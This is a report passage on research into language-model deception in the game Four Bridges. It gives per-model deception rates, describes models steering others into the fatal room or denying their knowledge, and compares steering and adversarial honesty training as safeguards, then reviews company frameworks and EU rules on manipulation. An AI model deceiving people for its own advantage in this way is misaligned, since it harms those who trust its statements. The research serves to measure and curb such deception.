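### Honesty in Four Bridges

Casey and colleagues compared steering with another safeguard in Four Bridges, the game in which one of four players knows which room is the death room. The players have 35 seconds to talk, then 35 seconds to choose their rooms. A player who enters the death room loses a point. They first tested eight models, each as the informed player in 49 games.

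The overall deception rate was 73%, but it varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in every game, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6% of games. Claude Opus 5 suggested the death room to another player in 90% of its games. Grok 4.6 more often stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone else there. If those games didn't count as deception, its rate would fall from 100% to about 31%.

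Even clear warnings often failed to keep other players out of the death room. At least one other player entered it in 81% of games in which the informed model identified the room, compared with 95% of other games. Players who questioned an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't.

Telling everyone that one player knew which room was dangerous made most models more honest and cut GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate from 90% to zero. This safeguard is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged, but it doesn't work on every model. Grok 4.6 made false statements in 28 of its 49 games under this condition. Across all the models, those that made false statements nearly always denied knowing which room was dangerous. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal made much less difference and clearly changed only Claude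 Opus 5, whose deception rate fell from 100% to 76%.

The researchers then tested two safeguards on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, playing with three copies of Gemma 4 31B. One was the first steering method described above, applied at four strengths. The other was CATCH, a form of adversarial honesty training that rewards honest answers over dishonest ones while disturbing the model's input in ways designed to make it fail.

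| Safeguard | Deceptive games | Games in which someone entered the death room | Games in which the informed model had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, strength 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steering, strength 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, strength 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, strength 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| CATCH | 6% | 22% | 37% |

Strength 0 still has some effect because it moves the model's state to an average honest value. Each condition had 49 games, so the difference between 0% and 6% is only three games and could easily be chance.

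The other players doubted the CATCH model's short warnings more often than the steered model's longer ones (37% of players compared with 4%), which may explain why more of them entered the death room. Measuring only what the model said would have missed this difference.

Honesty lowered the informed model's score, because the other players could then compete for the food. Casey and colleagues think this explains the last column better than lost ability does, though they can't rule out that possibility. They found no sign that either safeguard impaired play, but they had limited the model's private notes to 300 characters. When they removed the limit in other tests, stronger steering made the notes more repetitive.

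Qwen3.6-27B had not been trained on Four Bridges. A model rewarded for thousands of successful deceptions might need stronger steering, with a greater loss of ability, or might relearn the deception if training continued after CATCH.

### Company policies and EU law

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so a rise in a model's persuasiveness no longer triggers safeguards under it. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, it treated both as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement.

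Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but wrote that the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

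Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban depends on what a system does, regardless of whether it trained on games. It probably wouldn't cover a bluff that costs a shopper a few dollars, but it might cover a lie that persuades someone to hand over her savings.

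The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed, although OpenAI no longer tracks harmful manipulation under its own framework.

These rules mostly cover severe or large-scale harm, whereas the changes found so far in game-trained models are smaller, such as a shift from outright lies to evasive answers. He and colleagues recommend that anyone using this kind of training outside research monitor how deception changes inside and outside the games. A developer could do that with the matched copies described earlier, before deciding which of these safeguards the model needs.
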